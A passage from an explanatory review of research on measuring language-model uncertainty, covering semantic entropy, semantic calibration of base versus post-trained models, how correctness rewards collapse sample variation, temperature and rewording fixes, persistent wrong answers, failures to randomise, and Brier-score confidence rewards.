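With only ten samples, both quantities are rough estimates. Small samples also exaggerate semantic confidence, because it is measured on whichever answer happens to come out ahead. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one makes up an average of 69% of five samples, 62% of ten and 56% of fifty.

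### How semantic entropy compares with its rivals

The main drawback of semantic entropy is the extra computation, since each question needs five to ten answers instead of one. Kossen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether its semantic entropy would be high or low. The classifier needs only one answer, and it worked even on the state just before the answer's first token. It was worse at detecting wrong answers than methods that sample repeatedly.

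Another line of work tries to use information that the softmax discards. Adding 10 to every token's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities can't show whether the scores were high or low overall. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that low scores indicate unfamiliar material. Like semantic entropy, their method groups the answers by meaning, but it then averages the raw scores of the tokens in each group. In tests of two models on Chinese and English trivia questions, their method ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 81% of the time, compared with 70% to 77% for semantic entropy. The gain is largest where all samples agree, since semantic entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong. They didn't compare their method with any others.

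Semantic entropy performs less well in a broader comparison. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods of detecting false answers on 17 datasets with four main models. The table gives the average discrimination of five of these methods on question answering (50% is chance).

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy over five samples | 62.5% | 66.0% | 59.0% | 58.7% |
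| Similarity of wording between samples | 65.7% | 71.0% | 59.5% | 60.9% |
| Verbal confidence | 68.5% | 63.0% | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| Perplexity (average improbability of the answer's tokens) | 76.0% | 71.2% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| SAPLMA (classifier trained on internal states) | 81.0% | 76.0% | 80.9% | 74.0% |

Perplexity beat semantic entropy on all four models, even though it doesn't separate meaning from wording. One likely reason is that perplexity scores the particular answer under review, while semantic entropy gives one score for the whole question. In the example above, "Canberra" and "Melbourne" would get the same semantic entropy. Semantic entropy was also computed from only five samples, and it is zero for every question on which all five agree. SAPLMA has a different advantage, because it learns from answers already marked as right or wrong.

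The results also suggest that semantic entropy is sensitive to how it is calculated. Li and colleagues included the classifier from *Semantic Entropy Probes*, which takes little compute and is trained to approximate semantic entropy. On three of the four models, the classifier did better than semantic entropy itself, by 81% to 62.5% in one case. On school-level maths problems, semantic entropy was close to chance for both Llama models. The grouping step may be the cause, since two long solutions can reach the same number without each entailing the other.

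Semantic entropy, then, is not clearly better at detecting errors than methods that need less computation. It does directly measure how widely a model's answers vary in meaning, but to interpret that spread as uncertainty, we need to know whether it is calibrated.

### Why learning to predict text could produce calibrated answers

Base models learn to predict the next token and are not trained to give calibrated answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why their calibration could extend from tokens to the meanings of answers.

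They start with a collapsing function, $B$, which takes a question and an answer text and returns one of a finite number of classes. A function that returns the same class for "Paris" and "It's Paris" is a semantic collapsing function. Applying it to everything a model might write in reply to question $x$ turns the model into a classifier, with a probability $\pi_x(k)$ for each class $k$. The largest of these probabilities is the semantic confidence, and $k^*$ is the class that has it. The model is semantically calibrated if, for every level of confidence $c$,

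$$\Pr\left[\,B(x,y) = k^* \;\middle|\; \pi_x(k^*) = c\,\right] = c$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. Among questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, the most common answer is then right 70% of the time. This is close to the assumption behind the theorem that equates disagreement with error.

The definition covers only the leading answer. With a 7/2/1 split, it constrains the 70% but not the 20% or the 10%. Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration of the whole distribution too much to expect when there are many possible answers. Semantic entropy depends on all the shares, so it could be misleading even for a model that is perfectly calibrated in their sense.

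The argument for calibration rests on the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct text. Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 70% on a set of questions, but its leading answer is right on only 60% of them. An easy correction would lower its confidence to 60% by multiplying the probability of every text that expresses the leading answer by 6/7 and the probability of every other text by 4/3.

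On the 60% of questions where the leading answer is right, the correction raises the loss by $\ln(7/6) = 0.154$. On the other 40%, it lowers the loss by $\ln(4/3) = 0.288$. The average change is

$$0.6 \times 0.154 \;-\; 0.4 \times 0.288 \;=\; -0.023$$

The correction reduces the loss, so training that minimises the loss should already have made it. If the leading answer were right 70% of the time, no such correction would help.

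Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is semantically calibrated if and only if no reweighting of its leading answers, based on its confidence in them, would reduce its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model close to calibration has little to gain from reweighting and vice versa. The incentive to correct an error shrinks quickly as the error does. By the same arithmetic, correcting an error of 2 points instead of 10 would reduce the loss by only about 0.001 nats per answer, so the argument supports only approximate calibration.

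The difficulty is that a language model never outputs its semantic confidence. It writes one token at a time, and it would have to make the correction by adjusting the probability of each token. If the first token is "Canberra", the adjustment is simple: multiply its probability by 6/7. But the first token could also be "The", which might lead to any city. If a token leads to the answer Canberra with probability $g$, the right multiplier is

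$$\tfrac{6}{7}\,g + \tfrac{4}{3}\,(1-g)$$

This is 0.90 for a token that leads to Canberra 90% of the time and exactly 1 for one that leads there 70% of the time, so in the second case the correction has to come at later tokens. To apply the correction, the model must be able to estimate $g$ for every possible next token, including the first. It must therefore be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes anything, though it doesn't need to be able to identify the right answer.

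Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the full argument. They prove that calibration is equivalent to the absence of useful reweightings, but they assume that a base model leaves no easily learned improvement unused. Błasiok and colleagues proved a related result in 2024 about networks that reach the lowest possible loss for their size, which real training doesn't guarantee. To link a model's ability to predict its own answers with its ability to correct them, Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the model could compute the corrected probabilities, but not that training would find it.

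Another condition of the argument is that the questions resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect a language model to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. They use the argument to explain why image classifiers are often overconfident even though they too learn by minimising a loss. Developers often keep training a classifier after its loss on new images starts to rise, because its accuracy is still improving, whereas developers of language models monitor the loss and stop before it rises.

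### Testing base models, post-training and chain of thought

The theory leads to three predictions. Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training by reinforcement learning can break the calibration, because it doesn't minimise the same kind of loss. Chain of thought can also break the calibration, because a model that needs to work out an answer can't predict that answer before it starts reasoning.

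Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 experiments, using Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets of maths problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard for GPT models). They prompted the models to answer with a single word or phrase, a full sentence or, on the maths problems only, a chain of thought. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1. They automatically extracted the final answers from responses to the maths problems, and used another language model to group the factual answers by meaning.

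Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. Neither size nor accuracy noticeably affected calibration, whereas earlier research on multiple-choice questions found better calibration in larger models. A small model that is often wrong can be calibrated because its answers are widely spread.

The table gives a smoothed version of expected calibration error, in percentage points, for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2.

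| Model and style of answer | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Base, full sentence | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Base, chain of thought | 23.0 | 20.3 | 20.2 |
| Post-trained, short answer | 94.1 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| Post-trained, full sentence | 49.0 | 50.7 | 50.4 |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | 9.9 | 12.6 | 15.4 |

The errors of about 95 points should be treated with some caution. They are possible only if the models gave nearly the same answer every time and that answer was right on no more than about 6% of the questions. This suggests a problem with the short-answer format as well as with calibration. Qwen models often wrote out their reasoning when the prompt asked for a bare answer, and the researchers discarded those responses as too long, so the remaining ones may be unrepresentative. The full-sentence results don't have this problem, and their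 errors are still about 50 points.

Post-trained models were usually overconfident, which may be because rewarding correct answers encourages a model to always give the most likely one. Suppose that, given the available information, answer A has a 70% chance of being correct and answer B has a 30% chance. A model that samples in those proportions earns the reward 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), while one that always answers A earns it 70% of the time. The reward therefore favours a model with a semantic confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 70%.

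Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations uses the same loss as the original training, so the theory gives no reason to expect it to break calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on examples, and one that also went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Only the last was badly calibrated. This is the clearest evidence that the type of training matters, although it comes from a single family of models. In the abstract, they describe the damage from reinforcement learning as systematic, but the results fit the milder wording of their prediction, since many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and by very different amounts.

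With chain of thought, base models were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was right almost 100% of the time, but it often had only a modest lead over the others, so semantic confidence was well below accuracy. The same models were calibrated when they answered maths questions immediately, so the problem is not mathematics itself. Post-trained models with chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

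The same spread can therefore imply different chances of being right. When a base model answers directly and 70% of its samples agree, the leading answer has about a 70% chance of being right. For the same level of agreement, the chance is probably higher when a base model reasons first, and often lower when the model is post-trained.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition behind the theory. They gave each of five Qwen2.5 base models a small trainable add-on, which learned to predict the distribution of the model's final answers immediately after reading a GSM8K question. With chain of thought, this meant predicting the final answers before the model generated any reasoning. The better the add-on predicted the distribution, the better calibrated the model was. Both prediction and calibration were worst when the models used chain of thought and when the smallest model answered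 in full sentences.

Without knowing the correct answers, a user could in principle check whether a model can predict its own answers and, if it can, infer that it is calibrated. This partly addresses Kirsch and Gal's objection that checking calibration requires labels the user lacks. But the inference depends on the unproved steps, and the supporting evidence consists of 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset. The classifier from *Semantic Entropy Probes* provides some independent support for the condition, since it detected high or low semantic entropy before the model had written anything.

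### Taking information away

Another way to test whether spread reflects uncertainty is to change how much information a model has. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) borrows a standard from statistics. Statisticians can fill gaps in a dataset several times with different plausible values, and the differences between the completed datasets show how much uncertainty the gaps create. More missing data should produce larger differences. By analogy, a language model's answers should spread out more as its context shrinks.

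The experiment used 400 paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, with one question about each. GPT-4o-mini received the whole paragraph, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, or nothing. It answered each question ten times, in one to three words, at a temperature of 0.7. One question asked for the theme of Super Bowl 50. With the whole paragraph, the model gave the correct answer, "Golden anniversary", every time. With no text, its answers included "Legacy Game", "Celebration of Champions" and "Broncos vs. Panthers".

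Entropy rose steadily as the paragraphs got shorter and accuracy fell. It was about 80% lower with the full paragraph than with no paragraph. The share of the most common answer also fell, but much more slowly. This was clearest in 148 questions that van Buuren selected because the model depended on the paragraph to answer them. Without the paragraph, the model was right 5% of the time on these questions, but its most common answer still made up 52% of the sampled answers on average.

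The selection guarantees low accuracy without the paragraph, so the 5% is unsurprising. But van Buuren also required high entropy without the paragraph. This excludes questions where the model repeats one answer, which should keep the share down. The selection therefore doesn't easily explain the 47-point gap.

Entropy depends on all the answers, so it can differ between questions that have the same leading share. Ten answers that split 5/5 and ten that split 5/1/1/1/1/1 both have a leading share of 50%, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.50 nats. The second pattern is more typical of guessing. In practice, entropy had only a modest advantage. When the model saw half of each paragraph, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy between questions, compared with 19% for the leading share.

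The overconfidence is consistent with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, since GPT-4o-mini is a post-trained model. The sampling temperature also contributes. If each answer were a single token, and the leading answer had a probability of 30% while seven others had 10% each, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would raise the leading answer's share to 41%. Entropy and the leading answer's share come from the same samples, so a lower temperature reduces the entropy and raises the share.

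Removing the whole paragraph didn't always cause the answers to spread. On 54 of the 400 questions the model still consistently gave the right answer, presumably from memory, and on 41 it consistently gave a wrong one. Van Buuren tested only one model and counted different wordings as different answers, although the three-word limit makes this less of a problem. Van Buuren also cut the paragraphs from the end, so at the intermediate levels some still contained the sentence with the answer and others didn't.

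### Spread and the difficulty of the problem

A wide spread of answers could reflect a weakness of one model or a problem that is hard for models in general. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this general difficulty. They gave eight language models 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. For each model, they defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong. They compared that share with several signals from the model itself.

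Semantic entropy was calculated from seven answers to the original problem. A related signal, inconsistency under rewording, was calculated from one answer to each of seven versions of the problem, such as a dialogue or a Chinese translation, that all had the same content. Mean token entropy is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the whole solution. The table shows how well each signal's ranking of the problems matched their ranking by difficulty, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

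| Signal | E2H-AMC, all problems | HARP, all problems | E2H-AMC, correctly solved | HARP, correctly solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency under rewording | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Length of the solution | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Semantic entropy tracked difficulty about twice as well as token entropy. This is expected if token probabilities mix doubt about the answer with freedom of wording, because most tokens in a long solution are explanation and formatting. The comparison is inexact because Bao and colleagues measured semantic entropy on four models and token entropy on eight. Perplexity did better than semantic entropy in *OpenHalDet*, but the task there was to detect a model's own errors, and the question-answering tasks often called for short answers.

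The relationship also held among problems the model had solved correctly. For example, Qwen3-8B solved a problem about complex numbers that six of the eight models got wrong. Over the seven reworded versions, it gave the correct answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice. This spread suggested that the problem was hard, which was not apparent from the single correct answer.

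Among problems the model got wrong, the match for semantic entropy fell to 0.14. This may be partly because most of these problems were also hard for the other models, which leaves less variation in difficulty to detect.

The measure of difficulty is noisy. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings matched at 0.85 on E2H-AMC but only 0.52 on HARP. A single model's semantic entropy therefore predicted difficulty on HARP almost as well as one group's ranking predicted the other's. Difficulty for models also differs from difficulty for people. The models' rankings matched human-based ratings at 0.54 on E2H-AMC and 0.35 on HARP.

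Bao and colleagues tried using the consistency of answers to decide which problems a small model should pass to a stronger one. The stronger model often fails on the hardest problems too, so passing on those with the least consistent answers may not help the most. On the hardest group of problems in E2H-AMC, GPT-5.4 solved 33% and two smaller models solved none. On the next hardest group, GPT-5.4 solved 69% and the smaller models averaged 23%. On the easiest group, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than the smaller models.

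The researchers therefore passed on only problems with intermediate consistency, this time to GPT-5.5. Accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than with the best alternative rule in three of four tests, and 4.4 points higher in the fourth.

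## When answers stay constant although the model does not know

Sending a question to a reviewer whenever the sampled answers disagree works only if uncertainty produces disagreement. It mostly does in base models that answer directly, but often doesn't in assistants, because post-training can make a model repeat one answer whether or not there are good grounds for it.

### How rewards remove variation

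Suppose a question has two possible answers. Given the model's information, A is right with probability $p$, and the model chooses A with probability $q$. Training changes $q$ by widening or narrowing the gap between the two scores. The push on that gap depends on the type of training:

$$\text{predicting text: } \; p-q \qquad\qquad \text{earning a reward for right answers: } \; q(1-q)(2p-1)$$

When $p$ is 70%, text prediction pushes $q$ towards 70% and stops once $q$ gets there. The reward keeps pushing towards A as long as A is more likely to be right than B. Its push is 0.084 when $q$ is 70% and still 0.004 when $q$ is 99%, so the model moves ever closer to always answering A.

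Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the base model was calibrated and the penalty has weight $\beta$, training settles at a score gap of

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \;+\; \frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

The logarithm is the gap for a calibrated model, and the reward adds the fraction to it. With $p$ at 70% and $\beta$ at 0.1, the model answers A in 99% of samples. As the penalty gets weaker, we can learn less from its samples about the 30% chance that A is wrong.

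### What a higher temperature can repair

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported an early case in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Anthropic's largest base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But an assistant trained from them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer human raters prefer, was badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the miscalibration on three evaluations.

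The formula above may explain why one setting worked for all three. The reward adds more to the gap when the model's information favours A more strongly. For close decisions, this is nearly the same as multiplying every gap by a constant, which a higher temperature undoes. The table gives an example with $\beta = 1/3$, for which the right temperature for close decisions is 2.5.

| Chance that A is right | Model chooses A after reward training, T = 1 | Model chooses A at T = 2.5 |
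|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 70% | 89% | 69% |
| 90% | 99% | 86% |
| 98% | 99.9% | 94% |

The repair is good but leaves the model somewhat underconfident on the clearest decisions. The example is idealised, since Kadavath and colleagues rewarded raters' preferences instead of correctness.

Kadavath and colleagues called the test a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix. Raters would cause such a distortion if they favoured an answer for reasons unrelated to its truth. Suppose answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has 30%, but training adds 2 to B's score. The model then chooses A only 24% of the time. A temperature of 2.5 raises this to 39%, but no temperature can make A more likely than B.

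A single temperature setting can't correct both underconfidence and overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models using chain of thought were underconfident on easier maths problems and overconfident on harder ones. A higher temperature spreads out the answers to both, so it would tend to worsen the underconfidence on the easier problems.

When a model writes free text, a higher temperature affects every token, including those that were already right. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping from Meaning* that higher temperatures made more of GPT-3.5's answers wrong, but also made the spread of its answers a better guide to which ones were wrong. (They call this measure calibration, but it is discrimination in the sense used here.) Temperature wouldn't change the ranking of answers by confidence if confidence were read directly from the probabilities of two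 options. It can change the ranking when confidence comes from a few samples, because some sets of samples that were identical at a lower temperature differ at a higher one.

### Varying the question instead

Cox and colleagues had more success with rewording. They asked GPT-3.5 each question in six different wordings, took one answer to each, and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. On TriviaQA, this variation separated right answers from wrong ones 84.9% of the time, compared with 79.0% for six answers to one wording and 83.5% for twelve. Rewording the questions did not make the answers less accurate.

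They also compared the base version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the chat version, which Meta post-trained with human feedback. They took 1,000 questions from each of two collections and sampled twelve answers per question at a temperature of 0.6. The table gives the discrimination.

| | Base, one wording | Base, six wordings | Chat, one wording | Chat, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
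| TriviaQA | 87.5% | 88.1% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Natural Questions | 77.8% | 77.9% | 68.1% | 73.1% |

Rewording the prompt barely helped the base model, whose answers to a single wording were already about as informative as answers to several. Rewording recovered roughly half of what the chat model had lost. The chat model therefore still had some uncertainty that repeating the same prompt didn't reveal.

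Cox and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording by splitting the variation in the meaning of a model's answers into variation between wordings of a question and variation between samples from the same wording. With two wordings and six answers to each, differences between wordings accounted for 38.0% of the chat model's variation on TriviaQA and 34.0% of the base model's. On Natural Questions, the shares were 32.1% and 25.5%. Cox and colleagues estimate that the share would be about 17% even if wording had no effect, because averages of a few samples differ by chance.

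They conclude that post-training may make a model depend more on the exact words of a question. The share is weak evidence for this, because it also rises if the chat model's answers vary less between samples. Their formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which sets the share to 50% whenever all twelve answers are identical. Repeating answers more often therefore pulls a model's share towards 50%, which may explain part of the difference. It doesn't explain why the chat model's share was still slightly higher with six wordings, where both models were above 50%.

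### Wrong in every sample

Rewording helps only if some wording produces a different answer. Ma and colleagues looked at questions on which all of a model's samples had the same meaning, and found that in some datasets close to half of these shared answers were wrong. The following figures are inferred from their average precision scores, which equal the share of right answers when a measure never varies. For Qwen3-8B, about 44% of the unanimous answers were wrong on a set of Chinese questions and 25% on TriviaQA. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, the shares were 23% and 14%.

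These are shares of unanimous answers, and they don't reveal what share of all errors is unanimous. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, come closer to measuring that. They put factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and then retried the questions the models got wrong with paraphrases, different instructions and different decoding settings. They sorted the errors into three types:

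| Type of error | Only instructions to answer | One instruction allows "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Right in at least one retry | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, but expresses uncertainty at least once | 2% | 32% |
| Never right and never expresses uncertainty | 36% | 4% |

When the model was not invited to decline, 36% of its errors persisted through every retry. A model can give a different wrong answer each time, so 36% is an upper limit on the share of errors that repeat one answer throughout the test, and the true share could be much lower.

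The models may not have known all the answers in the 62%, either. Kim and colleagues treat one right answer as a sign of accessible knowledge, but a model that guesses with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will be right at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time.

The most encouraging result is that allowing the model to say "I don't know" reduced the most persistent type of error from 36% to 4%. But an error leaves this category if the model expresses uncertainty in even one retry, so someone who asks only once may still get a confident wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3, for example, guessed a birthday three times despite being allowed to decline.

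Methods based only on agreement, including semantic entropy, cannot distinguish a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one, because the samples match equally well in both cases. Their discrimination among unanimous answers is exactly 50%, which is chance level.

This limits how well agreement can separate errors from right answers. Suppose that 30% of a model's errors and 80% of its right answers are unanimous, and that agreement ranks the remaining cases perfectly. If we pair a random error with a random right answer, the error isn't unanimous in 70% of pairs, and agreement ranks all of these correctly. Both are unanimous in 24% of pairs, and agreement can only guess, so it gets half of these right on average. In the last 6%, only the error is unanimous, so agreement ranks the pair wrongly. The discrimination is therefore at most $70 + 12 = 82\%$.

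Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of the model's distribution, but it doesn't show whether the most likely answer is true. If a wrong answer has a probability of 98%, ten samples are unanimous 82% of the time and a hundred samples only 13% of the time. These percentages are the same for a right answer with a probability of 98%.

Distinguishing correct unanimous answers from wrong ones requires other information. Ma and colleagues used raw scores to raise discrimination among unanimous answers from 50% to between 59% and 67%, which still leaves many errors undetected. Kim and colleagues tested seven published uncertainty-based detectors. On average, these missed half of the stubborn errors that remained after the models were allowed to decline, though the miss rate varied widely between detectors. Detectors that read the model's internal state did better on stubborn errors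 than those that relied on its words.

Correcting stubborn errors was even harder. When the same seven methods flagged one, they led to a right answer only 4% of the time, compared with 30% for errors that a retry could fix. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the stubborn errors.

### When the user asks for variation

For some requests, a constant answer is wrong whatever the model knows. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model to flip a coin ten times each. Both answered "heads" every time, and both answered 4 on all ten rolls of a die. The coin result wasn't a coincidence, since both models gave "heads" an output probability of at least 99.8%, even when the prompt called the coin fair.

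Asking more explicitly for randomness sometimes made the choices less random. When DeepSeek was prompted to pick a playing card "uniformly at random", the average probability of the card it picked rose from 60% to 99%, and it picked the seven of hearts most often.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, show why this could matter in practice. They told three of Google's Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker can't predict the choice. Over 1,024 independent requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and server D only 0.1% of the time. An attacker who noticed the pattern and always attacked D would succeed in 99.9% of attempts, compared with 75% if the patrol had followed the instruction.

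Post-training seems to be part of the cause. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of OLMo3-7B, an openly available model, for a random digit without reasoning first, and recorded the probability of each digit. The base model gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%, with an entropy of 3.27 bits, close to the 3.32 bits of a perfectly even choice. The reasoning model gave 69% to the digit 3 and 15% to the digit 7, with an entropy of 1.46 bits. This is only one pair of models on one task, but the result matches what one would expect from the reward formula. Every digit is a valid reply and earns the same reward, so the reward does not restore an even spread once training has made it uneven.

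Gu and colleagues found that the choices of Qwen3 models never matched the requested distribution at any temperature they tried from 0 to 2. At temperatures from 2.5 to 10, the models still failed and often broke the required answer format. Showing the model all its earlier choices helped when it had to pick digits evenly, although it then tended to avoid repeating itself. The most reliable fix is to draw the random number outside the model. The strongest models could convert a random number they were given into a draw from a simple distribution, and failed only when they had to produce the randomness themselves.

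These failures don't show that a model is overconfident about facts. Researchers can check a factual answer's probability against how often such answers are right, but "heads" is never a wrong answer to a request to flip a coin. The 99.8% is the probability that the model will write "heads", not its estimate of how likely a real coin is to land on heads. Gu and colleagues found that models described the requested distribution correctly in their reasoning but then failed to draw from it.

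Varied answers can be just as misleading, because they may still usually be right. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100, meaning one that is the product of two smaller whole numbers. A model that picked integers in that range at random would be right about three times in four, yet its agreement across samples would be close to 1%. That low agreement is as poor a guide to its chance of being right as the constant "heads" is in the coin example.

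### Models compared with people

Researchers sometimes use repeated samples from a model in place of a group of people, for example to try out a survey. This requires the samples to differ as much as people do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, tested whether they do on 258 psychology experiments, many of which ask for judgements without a correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves. They asked each question ten times and compared the spread of the answers with the spread among human participants.

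| Model | Share of human variability in repeated samples |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% |
| Gemma 4 | 14% |
| Claude Opus | 10% |

In one experiment, participants saw three numbers produced by an unknown program (15, 39 and 35) and judged whether it was also likely to produce 41. Only two of the eleven participants (18%) said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. People may have noticed other patterns, such as that none of the three numbers was above 40, but the models' answers do not reflect such alternatives.

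Models can still describe variation that they don't produce. Wu and colleagues also asked each model to state how answers would be distributed across the response options. On the text experiments, the median distance between Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated distribution and the human one was 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.29 for the distribution of its own repeated answers. Asking the model for a distribution is therefore a better way to estimate how much people would disagree than sampling its answers.

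The human figure in the table comes from many people answering once each, while the model's figure comes from one model answering many times, so a low share in the table isn't evidence that the model is overconfident. The spread between people is more like the spread between separately trained models. A fairer comparison for repeated samples would be one person who answers the same question repeatedly with no memory of earlier answers.

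Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, make the same distinction. They asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate a person's ability from 1 to 5 after reading a sentence with "even" or "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake" would suggest that Mike has little ability, and "only Mike can bake a cake" that he has a lot. After "only" sentences, people's ratings averaged 4.31. The model answered 5 in every run at a temperature of 1, with 20 runs per sentence for each of four layouts of the rating scale.

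On a subset of the sentences, the ratings stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. This can happen when one rating's score is far above the others. If it is 12 higher than each of the other four, that rating still has a 99% probability at a temperature of 2. Brousse and Radpour point out that sampling such a model repeatedly produces noise around one judgement, whereas people's ratings differ because people interpret the sentence differently.

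### Rewards for calibrated confidence

If rewards for right answers destroy the information in a model's samples, a different reward might preserve it or put it somewhere else. Damani and colleagues proposed such a reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and states its confidence $c$ as a number between 0 and 1. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

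$$y - (c-y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals $p$, and it grows with $p$, so the model gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 when the model states 70% but only 0.40 when it states 100%. Damani and colleagues report that this training substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions the training didn't cover, while the usual reward for correctness made calibration worse.

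A logarithmic penalty also favours accurate probabilities, but it can be large enough to encourage deliberate errors. Suppose the best available answer has a 30% chance of being right. With a logarithmic penalty, giving that answer and stating 30% scores $-0.31$ on average. Giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% scores 0, which is higher. With the Brier penalty, the 30% answer scores 0.09 on average and is the better choice.

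This reward doesn't restore the variation between samples. The model still gets the highest reward by always giving the most likely answer, so ten samples may all contain the same answer, each with a stated confidence of 70%. A user would have to rely on the stated confidence, because the agreement between samples would still suggest certainty.

A model that reasons before it answers may reach the same answer by different routes, so its stated confidence can vary. If it states 60% or 80% at random when the true chance is always 70%, its expected reward is 0.01 lower than if it always stated 70%. This loss equals the variance of the stated confidence. But if the answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and those given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, the expected reward is 0.01 higher. The training therefore discourages variation in confidence only when it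 is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

A developer could also apply the penalty to the agreement between samples. The model would then score highest on a 70/30 question by giving answer A in 70% of its samples, which would make agreement a calibrated measure again. However, a single sample would be right only 58% of the time instead of 70%. A majority vote over many samples would still be right 70% of the time, but most users ask only once. Having the model state its confidence instead avoids this loss of accuracy.

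Neither reward can give the model information it lacks. On the Chinese questions where Qwen3-8B's samples were unanimous, about 56% of the answers were right. If nothing inside the model distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones, it could do no better than state 56% confidence for all of them. Users would then know not to trust the agreement, but they couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

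## How reasoning steps add or remove randomness

Many current assistants write a chain of thought before they answer, and they usually sample every token of it at random. A chance choice in the second sentence can therefore determine an answer that appears two pages later. By then the model gives that answer a probability close to 100%, however uncertain the answer was at the start.

### Open at the start, settled at the end

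Suppose a user asks which of two people, A or B, held an office in a certain year. Early in its reasoning, the model writes A's name with a probability of 60% and B's with 40%. It then gives the person it named as its final answer 95% of the time. Before the name appears, the probability that the final answer is A is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 59\%$, and the entropy of the final answer is 0.98 bits. Afterwards, one answer has a probability of 95% and the entropy is 0.29 bits, so a single token has removed 0.69 bits.

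The same split holds for a whole chain of thought:

$$H(\text{answer}) = I(\text{answer};\text{reasoning}) + H(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning})$$

The left side is the entropy of the final answer over complete reruns. The middle term, called mutual information, is the part of that entropy that comes from the choice of reasoning path. The last term is the average entropy that remains after the reasoning is written, and the output probability of the final answer reflects only this term. When the reasoning ends in "so the answer is A", the last term is close to zero. Nearly all the variability in the decision then comes from the path, and the probability of the final token reflects almost none of it.

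Each new token also changes the distribution of answers that the model would reach from that point. These changes cancel out on average, since 59% is the average of 95% and 5% weighted by the chance of each name. The entropy of the answer stays level or falls on average, although an unlikely token, such as "Wait", can raise it in a single run. Over all runs, the reasoning steps therefore add no variability beyond what existed at the first token. This applies only within one way of answering. The same model may spread its answers more or less widely when it answers directly, and in base models the difference is large enough to break semantic calibration.

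### Finding the tokens that decide the answer

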